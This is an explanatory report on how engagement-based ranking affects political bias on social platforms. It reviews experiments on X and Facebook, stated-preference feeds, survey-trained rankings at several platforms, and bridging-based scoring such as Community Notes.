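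Even a perfect test on a small share of users would miss what happens when a whole platform changes. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025), written at the games platform Roblox, defines this error as the effect measured in a partial test minus the effect of a full launch. During a test, creators still make content for the old ranking, and the new ranking learns largely from data the old one produced. At Roblox, changes to the ranking objective brought small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch.

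The error could make the measured effect on bias too small or too large. Stray and colleagues expect creators to become more constructive if platforms reward it, which would add to the effect they measured. But creators could learn to write hostile posts that the classifier doesn't recognise.

Assigning creators instead of users to the two rankings creates another problem, because the creators compete for the same views. Suppose a new rule scores posts more generously, and half the creators get it. They might take 60 of every 100 views, which would look like a gain of 50% over the other half. If every creator got the new rule, each half would again get 50. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) reports a case in which ignoring this competition would have led a platform to launch the worse algorithm. The short-video app Kwai therefore divides both users and creators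 between the two versions, according to *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025).

The recommender can also adapt. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo and Yao, 2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform that was meant to curb late-night use but increased it by 14.75%. People liked the promoted videos, the recommender learned from their response, and the effect lasted for weeks after the experiment ended.

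## What does engagement ranking add to a political feed?

Researchers have replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones for thousands of people on large platforms. These experiments show how ranking affects people's opinions as well as their feeds, but they are a crude test of an optimisation target because they change much more than the target.

### Switching the ranking on and off at X

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active American users to keep to one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer. X took no part in the study. Of the 4,965 people who completed it, 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

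About three quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed, which was the default. The experiment therefore tested both switching ranking on for some of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed and switching it off for some of the 3,759 who had been using the ranked one.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A language model sorted the posts into categories, some of which overlap.

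| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |

The ranked feed was further to the right than the chronological one, because conservative posts gained more from the ranking than liberal ones did. Liberal posts were still about twice as common in both feeds, probably because the participants included more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

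Switching on the ranking made people use X more and moved their opinions to the right. After seven weeks, 25% of those who had switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Those who had switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. On an index of all these opinions, the shift was 0.12 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, though the data are compatible with a shift of anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, but the sample was too small to establish this.

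The ranking did not make people more hostile to the other party. An index that combined partisanship with affective polarisation changed by −0.004 SD, and the reported figures rule out a rise of more than about 0.03 SD. The estimate is unusually precise for a sample of this size, probably because few people change party in seven weeks, so their earlier answers predict the later ones very well. Affective polarisation on its own may be less stable, so the ranking could have had a larger effect on it.

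Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The opinion index moved 0.017 SD further to the right, and the data rule out a shift back to the left larger than about 0.03 SD. The difference between the two tests is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why the shift did not reverse

Gauthier and colleagues argue that the ranking has this effect by changing whom people follow. Participants who switched to the ranked feed then followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 SD. If they had switched back to the chronological feed at the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts would have been 60% more common in it than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. There was no such difference before the study.

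People who switched the ranking off, however, did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. If the ranking had introduced them to some of those accounts in earlier years, they would still have seen those accounts' posts.

This explanation fits the data, but only 556 people who started on the chronological feed shared the list of accounts they followed. Nobody in the study had the ranking switched on and then off again, which would have been the most direct test of whether its effects persist.

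The two groups may also have differed from the start. People had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who did might be more sensitive to ranking than those who had never minded it. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match in age, education and other characteristics, and the results held. They acknowledge that reweighting can't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

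### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

In an earlier experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The study was a collaboration with Meta, which owns both platforms, but the academics had the final say over what it published.

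The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Removing the ranking therefore cut time spent by about a fifth. On Facebook, the chronological feed had 43% less uncivil content than the ranked feed, but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, though such sources made up only 2.6% of feeds on average.

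None of this had a detectable effect on affective polarisation, political knowledge or the other key attitudes in the study. The participants had been using ranked feeds, the default on both platforms, so the experiment corresponds to switching the ranking off on X, which had no effect on opinions either. The results are therefore compatible with those from X, but they don't show what would have happened if people used to a chronological Facebook had switched to a ranked one.

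The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, suggested other possible reasons for the lack of an effect. Three months may have been too short, the platforms had already been part of people's lives for years, and people also get political information elsewhere.

The study also had a problem with its control group, which used Facebook's ranked feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to that feed's ranking during the experiment, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate dataset from Meta, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election.

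Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 41% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, affected only the ranked feed, and applied to the last 50 of the experiment's 90 days, the share would have been roughly 32% lower without them. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them.

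Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a comparison with a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues object that the ranking changed partway through the experiment, which the paper did not report. They did not measure attitudes, so their letter doesn't show that the finding on polarisation is wrong. However, Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* notes that the emergency measures also aimed to slow viral content and moderate more inflammatory posts. If these measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the experiment could have missed a benefit of leaving the usual feed.

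### Posts that clash with users' values

The comparison at X mixed two changes, because the ranked feed reorders posts from followed accounts and also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Epstein and colleagues looked only at the reordering in their study of 715 users' values, for which they collected feeds in September and October 2024.

They compared two orderings of the 19 values, one by importance to the user and one by how strongly the ranking favoured posts that expressed them. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings are identical, −1 that they are opposite, and 0 that they are unrelated.

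Users mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with a correlation of 0.30 between their own values and those in the accounts' posts. The correlation between users' values and those the ranking promoted was −0.15 on average, with −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The ranking therefore conflicts modestly with Democrats' values and hardly at all with Republicans'.

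The paper's proposed explanation is replies. The table shows how closely users' values matched those in the posts they reacted to.

| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In the study, likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, so they don't support Stanford HAI's summary that people engage more with content they disagree with. Only Democrats' replies went to posts that clashed with their values, and only slightly. But X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to the code it released in 2023, so Democrats who argue with posts they dislike may be shown more of them.

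The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis covers 961 reactions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say future work must test the mechanism causally.

The gap between the parties may also have a simpler cause. The ranking favoured posts that expressed tradition, rule-following and the security of society over posts about caring and concern for all people. The paper appears to estimate a single set of these effects for all users. If so, Democrats would get a lower correlation whenever they rated tradition lower than Republicans did, even if the ranking had learned nothing from their replies.

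Changes to the weight on replies, such as X's increase for friends' posts, could provide better evidence. According to 404 Media, the former X executive Nikita Bier said that reply predictions had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke angry responses, and that the increase had reduced it by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the weights matter a great deal, but 404 Media's report includes no data that outsiders could use to check the figure.

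### What a chronological feed favours

All these studies use the chronological feed, or the posts of followed accounts, as a baseline, but that doesn't make the chronological feed neutral.

A chronological feed favours accounts that post a lot. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, of which 95 post once a day and five post 40 times a day. Those five write 200 of the day's 295 posts, or 68%. The user chose to follow them, but probably didn't mean to give them two thirds of the feed. News outlets usually post far more often than ordinary people, so posting frequency may explain part of their large share of X's chronological feed. If a ranking cuts that share, comparing it with the chronological feed alone can't show whether it is demoting journalism or correcting for how often outlets post.

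A chronological feed can be more one-sided than a ranked one. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed Twitter feeds from February 2023 that Milli and colleagues had collected, and found that users saw accounts popular with their own side more consistently in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar pattern for Democrats, who saw conservative posts as 5.4% of the political posts in their chronological feed and 9.3% in their ranked one. A ranking can therefore show people more posts from the other side and still choose posts that annoy them.

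Past rankings also affect the chronological feed, because they influence whom people follow. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, seven weeks were enough to change what participants' chronological feeds would contain. For someone who has used a ranked feed for years, comparing the two feeds today could understate the ranking's total effect, because the comparison leaves out any accounts the ranking has already led them to follow.

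A feed also reflects other people's choices about what to repost. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* distinguishes three ways posts spread, through subscriptions, networks and algorithms, and notes that real platforms mix them. A chronological feed removes the ranking, but an angry post can still spread from person to person through reposts.

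Policymakers have many alternatives to consider besides the chronological feed. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert group on recommender systems, calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones "a false choice".

### The target or the owner?

Gauthier and colleagues measured the effect of X's whole ranking system, including its engagement target, its method for finding posts from accounts users didn't follow, and any adjustments the company had made. Elon Musk bought the company the year before the study and publicly endorsed Trump the year after, so the lean to the right could have come from the engagement target or from Musk's influence.

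Some evidence suggests that the bias comes from the engagement target. Efstratiou and colleagues describe a study by Twitter staff and academics, done before Musk's takeover, that compared ranked and chronological feeds with about 2 million users and found that the ranking already favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift in opinions could be a by-product of ranking by engagement. On this view, the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative, and opinions could shift in a different direction in other countries.

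Efstratiou and colleagues' results fit this explanation only partly. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed, but the gain disappeared after the team controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to or reposted it. An engagement target would likely reward agitating posts from either side.

In a sample balanced between left and right, Musk's posts appeared in 179 of 376 ranked feeds, compared with 94 of the chronological ones. A reply from such a popular account brings attention, which any engagement ranking would pick up. But the same pattern would appear if the company had deliberately promoted its owner, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

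Facebook's emergency changes show that a company can alter a political feed considerably by adjusting its ranking. An experiment that switches the whole system on or off can't separate the effects of these adjustments from the effect of the optimisation target. To isolate the target's effect, X would have to change only the weights on predicted engagement. Outside researchers can get closer to this with custom feeds on Bluesky, such as Brady's, because those feeds don't include a platform owner's adjustments.

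## Does ranking by what users say they want reduce the bias?

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one shows what the ranking adds, but not whether users wanted it. Milli and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users that question in February 2023, then used the answers to build a third feed that ranked the same posts by stated preference.

### Three feeds from the same posts

For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts the user followed. Users rated all the posts in random order. For each post, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also judged how far left or right the post was, whether it was hostile to the opposing side, and how it made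 them feel about each side. More than half of the users repeated the exercise with new posts later that month, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

To build the third feed, the researchers gave each post 1 point if the user wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see them. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring posts, with ties broken at random. The table shows how each feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. The last column shows results for a variant that ranked hostile posts below other posts with the same score.

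| Measure | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile posts lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship of posts | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Reader's feeling towards own side | +0.08 | +0.09 | 0.00 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
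| Wish to see such posts | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Wish to see such posts, political only | −0.18 | +0.79 | +0.81 |

The first column contains the main results. Milli and colleagues preregistered 26 outcomes for the engagement feed, and every significant result remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Users wanted the posts in the engagement feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, but they wanted its political posts less.

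Posts that users didn't consider political counted as zero for partisanship and hostility, so a feed could score higher on both just by containing more political posts. But political posts in the engagement feed were also more often hostile to the opposing side (46%, compared with 38% in the chronological feed).

The stated-preference feed was much less angry and partisan than the engagement feed, but no calmer than the chronological one. On average, a feed of ten posts contained about 1.2 hostile posts under engagement ranking, 0.9 under stated preference and 0.85 in chronological order. Most of the improvement came from undoing what engagement ranking had added. As expected, users wanted to see the posts much more, because the researchers had ranked the feed by users' answers to that question.

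The stated-preference feed was less hostile than the engagement feed almost entirely because it showed fewer attacks on the user's own side. Posts attacking the user's opponents made up 33% of its political posts, almost the same as the engagement feed's 34%. It also had a larger share of political posts from the user's own side, and a smaller share from the other side, than either of the other feeds. Users still felt colder towards the other side after reading it than after reading the chronological feed, and on this measure it did not differ significantly from the engagement feed.

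### A small penalty for hostility

The variant subtracted half a point from hostile posts. A hostile post the user wanted still scored 0.5, more than any post the user was indifferent to, so the penalty only affected the order of posts that had received the same answer. Even so, it cut the share of political posts attacking the user's opponents from 33% to 17%, and the feed no longer showed users more of their own side than the engagement and chronological feeds did. These results are probably connected, because attacks on a user's opponents usually come from the user's own side.

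The penalty had such a large effect because ties were common. Users could choose from only three answers, and they wanted to see more than half of the chronological posts, so there were often about as many wanted posts as places in the feed. A seven-point scale would produce fewer ties, so the same rule would remove fewer hostile posts.

A real platform would choose from far more posts than the study did. On average, the two original feeds shared more than two of their ten posts, which left a pool of about 18. The new ranking kept more than half of them, while X now shows roughly 1% of its candidates. A larger pool could change the result in either direction. Stricter selection amplifies any lean in the scores, as in the earlier example of the in-group bonus, so the feed might become much more one-sided. But a larger pool could also include more civil posts from the other side, which may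 have been scarce in the study because half the pool came from Twitter's most engaging posts. Milli and colleagues point out that users might have welcomed such posts.

The analysis of the stated-preference feed was exploratory, and 77% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The study also measured participants' reactions to single posts just after they read them, so it can't show whether any of the three feeds would change people's attitudes over months.

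### Why race and party give different results

Audits of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that News Feed favoured posts by people of the user's own race or, in India, religion, although users' ratings showed little such preference. Ranking by stated preference would therefore have reduced this bias on Facebook, whereas on Twitter it increased the share of posts from the user's own party.

The two studies measured different things, which explains part of the contrast. Agan and colleagues compared posts that users wanted equally. By that standard, a feed sorted by users' own answers, with ties broken at random, cannot have in-group bias. Milli and colleagues measured how one-sided the feed was, and a feed sorted by users' answers can still be very one-sided if users value posts from their own side more.

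Users' ratings favoured their party but not their race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism is partly deliberate. This is plausible, because many people would defend preferring posts they agree with, but few would defend preferring friends of their own race. The users' tolerance of attacks on their opponents also fits this explanation. If they had objected to hostility in general, ranking by their answers should have reduced attacks on both sides.

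However, neither the Twitter study nor the Facebook audits varied how long people thought before answering, so they can't show that the political preference was deliberate. There are at least three other explanations:

- Party affects what a post says much more than race does. A friend of another race may post a holiday photo like anyone else's, but a post from the other party often argues against the reader's views or insults the reader's side. Someone could dislike such posts without any prejudice against their authors.
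- The Facebook users gave their ratings aloud to an interviewer, while the Twitter users filled in an online survey. People may also be more willing to admit favouring their party than their race.
- The engagement ranking had chosen about half of the Twitter posts, and it favoured hostile ones. Users may have rejected the other side's most provocative posts, not the other side as such.

The engagement feed gives some support to the last explanation. In the chronological feed, 48% of political posts came from the user's side and 11% from the other side. In the engagement feed, the shares were 50% and 16%, so the ranking raised the other side's share more than that of the user's own side. If haste only made people less likely to engage with the other side, it would not produce this pattern on its own. But engagement can also come from dislike, as with Democrats' replies on X.

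Researchers could adapt the film experiment to test the explanation by showing people equally civil posts from both parties and randomly assigning some participants to choose in a hurry. If political favouritism is mostly deliberate, it should be about as strong among people with plenty of time as among those who are rushed.

### Letting users choose the values

Instead of rating single posts, users can say which values they want their feed to reflect. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested this with 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value, where 0 means that the post doesn't express the value or contradicts it. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranked posts by

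score(i) = Σᵥ wᵥ · sᵥ(i)

where wᵥ is the weight on value v and sᵥ(i) is how strongly post i expresses it. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −1. A post about volunteers with a caring score of 5 gets 5 points. A colleague's news of an award, with 6 for achievement, gets 3 points, and a politician's boast, with 4 for power and 2 for achievement, gets −3.

In the first experiment, 141 users of X saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They picked out the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In the second experiment, 250 users set the weight of each value themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed more than one, 62%. Users' weights correlated only 0.39 on average with their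 questionnaire answers, so what people value in life only partly predicts what they want to read about.

The re-ranked feeds contained more about the welfare of others, while X's feeds had been dominated by pleasure and novelty. But participants' ability to recognise a feed doesn't show that they preferred it, and the experiments did not measure hostility or the balance between parties. The formula doesn't necessarily reduce hostility or partisan imbalance. A furious attack on a party in the name of equality could score as high on equality as a polite appeal, and its rudeness would lower its ranking only if it also expressed a value that the user had marked down. The value closest to civility, avoiding upsetting or harming other people, was the only one that participants recognised less than half the time (47%, with just 17 participants).

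Ranking by values could push the feeds of different parties' supporters further apart. If supporters of two parties give tradition and equality different weights, their feeds will diverge even though the system has no data on party. The paper acknowledges the risk that users will see only posts that reinforce their views, and suggests limiting how far anyone can mute a value. Its participants used the controls in only one session, so it is unknown how their feeds or choices would change over time.

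The method of asking also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview and others filled in a structured form. The interview group preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. For the form group, the figures were 33% and 28%, which is no clear improvement over the baseline. People may know what they want but find it hard to express as settings.

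### Predicting the answers nobody gives

Milli and colleagues had an answer for every post they ranked, but platforms have answers for very few. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report that Kuaishou shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views and that users answer fewer than 2% of these surveys, which works out to under 100 answers per million views.

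Platforms train a model on users' survey answers to predict the answers they didn't collect, as YouTube does with its star ratings. They can then add the predicted probability of a favourable answer to the ranking score, with its own weight. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a formula at TikTok, with separate predictions of whether a user will say they dislike a video or find it inappropriate.

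If one model learns from both survey answers and behaviour, the far more numerous clicks and viewing times can outweigh the survey answers. Kuaishou therefore gives the survey answers their own small set of parameters. It then trains the main ranking to agree more closely with this part of the model, using direct preference optimisation, which developers also use to train language models on people's choices between responses.

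A low response rate would matter less if the people who answered were typical of all users. At TikTok, some users are much more willing to answer surveys than others, so Yu and colleagues predict each user's chance of answering and weight every answer by the inverse of that chance. Suppose a platform surveys 500 keen users, of whom 80% are satisfied, and 500 casual users, of whom 40% are satisfied. The true average is 60%. If 10% of the keen users and 1% of the casual users answer, the platform hears from 50 keen users, 40 of them satisfied, and 5 casual users, 2 of them satisfied. The unweighted average is 76%. Counting each keen user's answer 10 times and each casual user's answer 100 times gives the true average of 60%.

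This correction works only if the people who answer resemble the others in their group. Suppose dissatisfied casual users are more likely to answer, so that only one of the five answers from casual users is favourable. The weighted average then falls to 50%, and the error can't be detected from the data. Each of those five answers also moves the average by 10 percentage points, so chance affects it greatly.

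Survey timing can also exclude opinions. Kuaishou surveys users only after they have watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, so it learns little about videos that people skip at once. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Meta avoided this by showing surveys at random, including after skipped videos.

Polite answers are harder to correct, because they would remain even if everyone responded. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 young Americans curated a feed for an invented person instead of themselves, which was meant to reduce politeness. They rated the resulting feeds as more satisfying than an engagement-based one, and the news sources were more reliable. However, people may choose worthier reading for someone else than for themselves, and the study excluded four people whose stated preferences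 matched their behaviour. If politeness also led the Twitter users to overstate their interest in the other party, their real preference for their own side is stronger than Milli and colleagues found.

### When survey predictions lean on engagement

The problem most relevant to in-group bias is that models that predict what users say they want often use predicted engagement as an input. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that uses the main ranking model's existing predictions, along with some new features, to predict how well a video matches a user's interests. Reusing those predictions is an efficient way to learn from few user answers, but it can bring the bias in engagement back into the ranking.

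In the earlier model of hasty clicks, a user wants two posts equally but has a 73% chance of clicking on the in-group post and a 65% chance for the out-group post. Suppose the survey model has learned that the probability of a favourable answer is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of a click. It then predicts a 64% chance of a favourable answer for the in-group post and 59% for the out-group post, although the user would give the same answer to both. The gap shrinks from eight points to about five, but the in-group post still ranks first.

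The model could learn to remove the gap, as in the first correction that Agan and colleagues proposed, if it had enough answers and features that reveal the group. With few answers, it may not learn to do so. Bakhshi and colleagues' model penalises large weights. This is a standard protection against chance patterns, but it also shrinks any correction supported by little evidence. A platform could check for the problem by comparing predicted and actual answers separately for in-group and out-group posts. Neither of Meta's two reports includes this comparison.

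### What platforms' own tests found

Several platforms have tested survey-trained rankings on their users. On Facebook Reels, Meta's short-video feed, a survey-trained interest model was more accurate at selecting videos that matched users' interests, raising the share of correct selections from 48% to 63%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports fewer generic popular videos and more niche ones, which would mean less popularity bias, but it gives no figures.

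At TikTok, launching the survey model reduced reports by 1.8% and dislikes by 2.6%, according to Yu and colleagues. Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou's system improved satisfaction in live tests and is now in use.

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions, with about 60,000 to 76,000 answers each from users in 18 countries. One asked whether a video was worth the user's time, another how well it matched the user's interests, and the third how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like it. They tested whether each answer helped predict if the user would come back the next day. Adding answers to the third question raised accuracy from 78% to 83%, while the other two made no significant difference.

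The ranking adjusts a video's existing score using the predicted probability of a favourable answer to the third question. A video gets a fixed bonus if that probability is above 0.76, and a penalty that grows as the probability falls further below 0.38. Other videos keep their scores. The penalty threshold was chosen to give 60% precision, so about 40% of the predictions that led to a penalty would be wrong. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

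When a platform chooses survey questions by how well the answers predict return visits, ranking by those answers becomes more like ranking for retention. People who scroll out of habit may correctly say they expect to return, even though they wish they wouldn't. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that answer would reflect both the impulsive and the reflective self. Asking whether the video was worth their time comes closer to what the reflective self wants, but such a platform would reject that question.

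The interest question did no better in that comparison, yet Meta says that ranking by it improved retention on Reels. Both can be true, because people's answers can add little to a forecast of who will return even if ranking by those answers gives people more reason to return. A platform therefore can't judge a survey question only by how well the answers predict who will return.

All these rankings still include predicted engagement, so the tests measure the effect of adding survey answers to it, not of replacing it. The published results cover satisfaction, reports and activity, but not whether posts by one party or race gained at another's expense. A platform could find out by asking a sample of users in both groups of its next test the questions from the Twitter and Facebook audits.

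## Does ranking by approval across political divides reduce the bias?

In Milli and colleagues' study, ranking by stated preference barely reduced posts attacking the user's political opponents, because users said they wanted to see such posts. The opponents would probably have said they didn't, so a ranking that also counted their answers could move these posts down without anyone labelling them as hostile.

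Bridging-based ranking favours content that usually opposed groups both approve of. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a paper on the subject, describes the aim as "the building of mutual understanding and trust across divides". Approval from both sides is a proxy for that aim, and there are several ways to calculate it.

### From two approval rates to one score

Suppose a network has equal numbers of supporters from two parties. The table shows what share of each party likes each of three posts, and three ways of turning those shares into a score.

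| Post | Party 1 | Party 2 | Average | Lower of the two | Lower divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 0.33 |
| B | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | 50% | 0.91 |
| C | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.00 |

Counting likes amounts to ranking by the average, which puts A first. Ranking by the lower of the two figures puts B first, because a post then needs support from both parties to do well. Ranking by how evenly support is split between the parties puts C first, although hardly anyone likes it.

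A personalised engagement feed would show A first to supporters of party 1 and B first to supporters of party 2. Ranking by the lower of the two parties' figures shows everyone B first, so a supporter of party 1 gets a post with a 55% chance of a like instead of one with a 90% chance. This corrects a bias if party 1's supporters favour A because of hasty likes, but overrides what they want if they really value A more.

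Posts with no political content could rank above all three. A photo of a dog might get 80% approval from both parties, so a feed ranked purely by the lower of the two parties' approval rates could become less hostile mainly by dropping political posts.

### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from viewpoint

X already uses a form of bridging for Community Notes, which are short corrections or explanations that volunteers write for other people's posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X shows the note to everyone if its score is high enough. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues introduced the scoring method in *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper named after an earlier version of the feature.

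The method is a kind of matrix factorisation, which explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each person and each item. It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

r̂(u, n) = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains the terms:

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is how generous rater u is compared with other raters.
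- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating if the two are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.
- iₙ is the helpfulness that the other terms do not explain, and X uses it as the note's score.

The model has no labels for who is on the left or the right, so it fits the positions that best predict the ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that an ordinary recommender would use the product fᵤ · fₙ to show people the items closest to their own position. Community Notes estimates the product to exclude its effect from a note's score.

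According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if its score, iₙ, is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is at most −0.08. Notes in between need more ratings.

Suppose A and B from the table are notes, μ is 0.15, all raters are equally generous, and supporters of the two parties sit at +1 and −1 on the viewpoint scale. If each note gets a great many ratings, split equally between the parties, its iₙ is its average rating minus μ. A gets an iₙ of 0.45 and an fₙ of 0.30, since 0.15 + 0.45 ± 0.30 gives 0.90 and 0.30. B gets an iₙ of 0.375 and an fₙ of 0.025. A therefore passes the threshold and B does not, whereas ranking by the lower figure would put B first.

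The formula differs from a simple average when one side does most of the rating. Suppose only supporters of party 1 have rated A. Their ratings average 0.90, which is 0.75 above μ, and the model could fit this difference with helpfulness, viewpoint or both. To keep a few ratings from having too much influence, the fitting process adds a penalty of 0.15 × iₙ² + 0.03 × fₙ². The coefficient for helpfulness is five times the one for viewpoint, so the penalty for reaching 0.75 is smallest when iₙ is 0.125 and fₙ is 0.625. The note's score is then far below 0.40, despite its high ratings.

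*Two Fault Lines* mentions a further safeguard in the live system, a rule that fₙ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. This would exclude A when only one party has rated it, but not when both have. According to *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026), X also measures prediction errors differently from the simple model, though this doesn't affect how the penalty divides the 0.75.

The penalty also makes the system slow. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that it has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. Note A, whose score would eventually settle at 0.45, would therefore need about 72 ratings to reach 0.40. The model covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X refits it every hour.

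A single scale of viewpoints can also miss some disagreements. X uses one scale to avoid fitting chance patterns, and expects to add more as its data grow. Suppose city dwellers rate a note 0.90, people in the countryside rate it 0.30, and each party is split evenly between the two groups. Both parties then give the note the same average rating, so the model gives it an fₙ of zero and scores it like A.

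The system's accuracy also depends on which notes raters choose to rate. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), it made fewer mistakes when raters tended to choose notes from the other side, but real raters may do the reverse. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that once the model has allowed for viewpoint, it gives all raters equal influence, however good their judgement.

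### Opinions after reading a bridging feed

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) tested bridging on a small imitation of a social network. The study also appeared in 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*.

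First, 497 Americans upvoted, downvoted or passed on 12 short arguments about each of six topics. Then 995 others stated their opinion on each topic from 0 to 100, read three of the arguments, and stated it again. Burton and colleagues randomly assigned each of these readers to one of five ways of choosing the three arguments:

- at random
- by the total number of upvotes and downvotes
- by upvotes from the reader's own side, liberal or conservative, to imitate a personalised engagement feed
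- by how evenly upvotes were split between liberals and conservatives, which was the bridging feed
- by upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own side, which the team called intelligence-based ranking and meant to bring up good arguments that the reader's side neglects

Three topics, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, had no correct answer. For these, the team drew 10,000 groups of 100 readers from each condition and measured how far opinions within each group converged. The bridging groups converged more than the personalised groups in 65% of comparisons, but more than the groups shown three randomly picked arguments in only 35%. Against the other two rankings, the figures were 38% and 33%.

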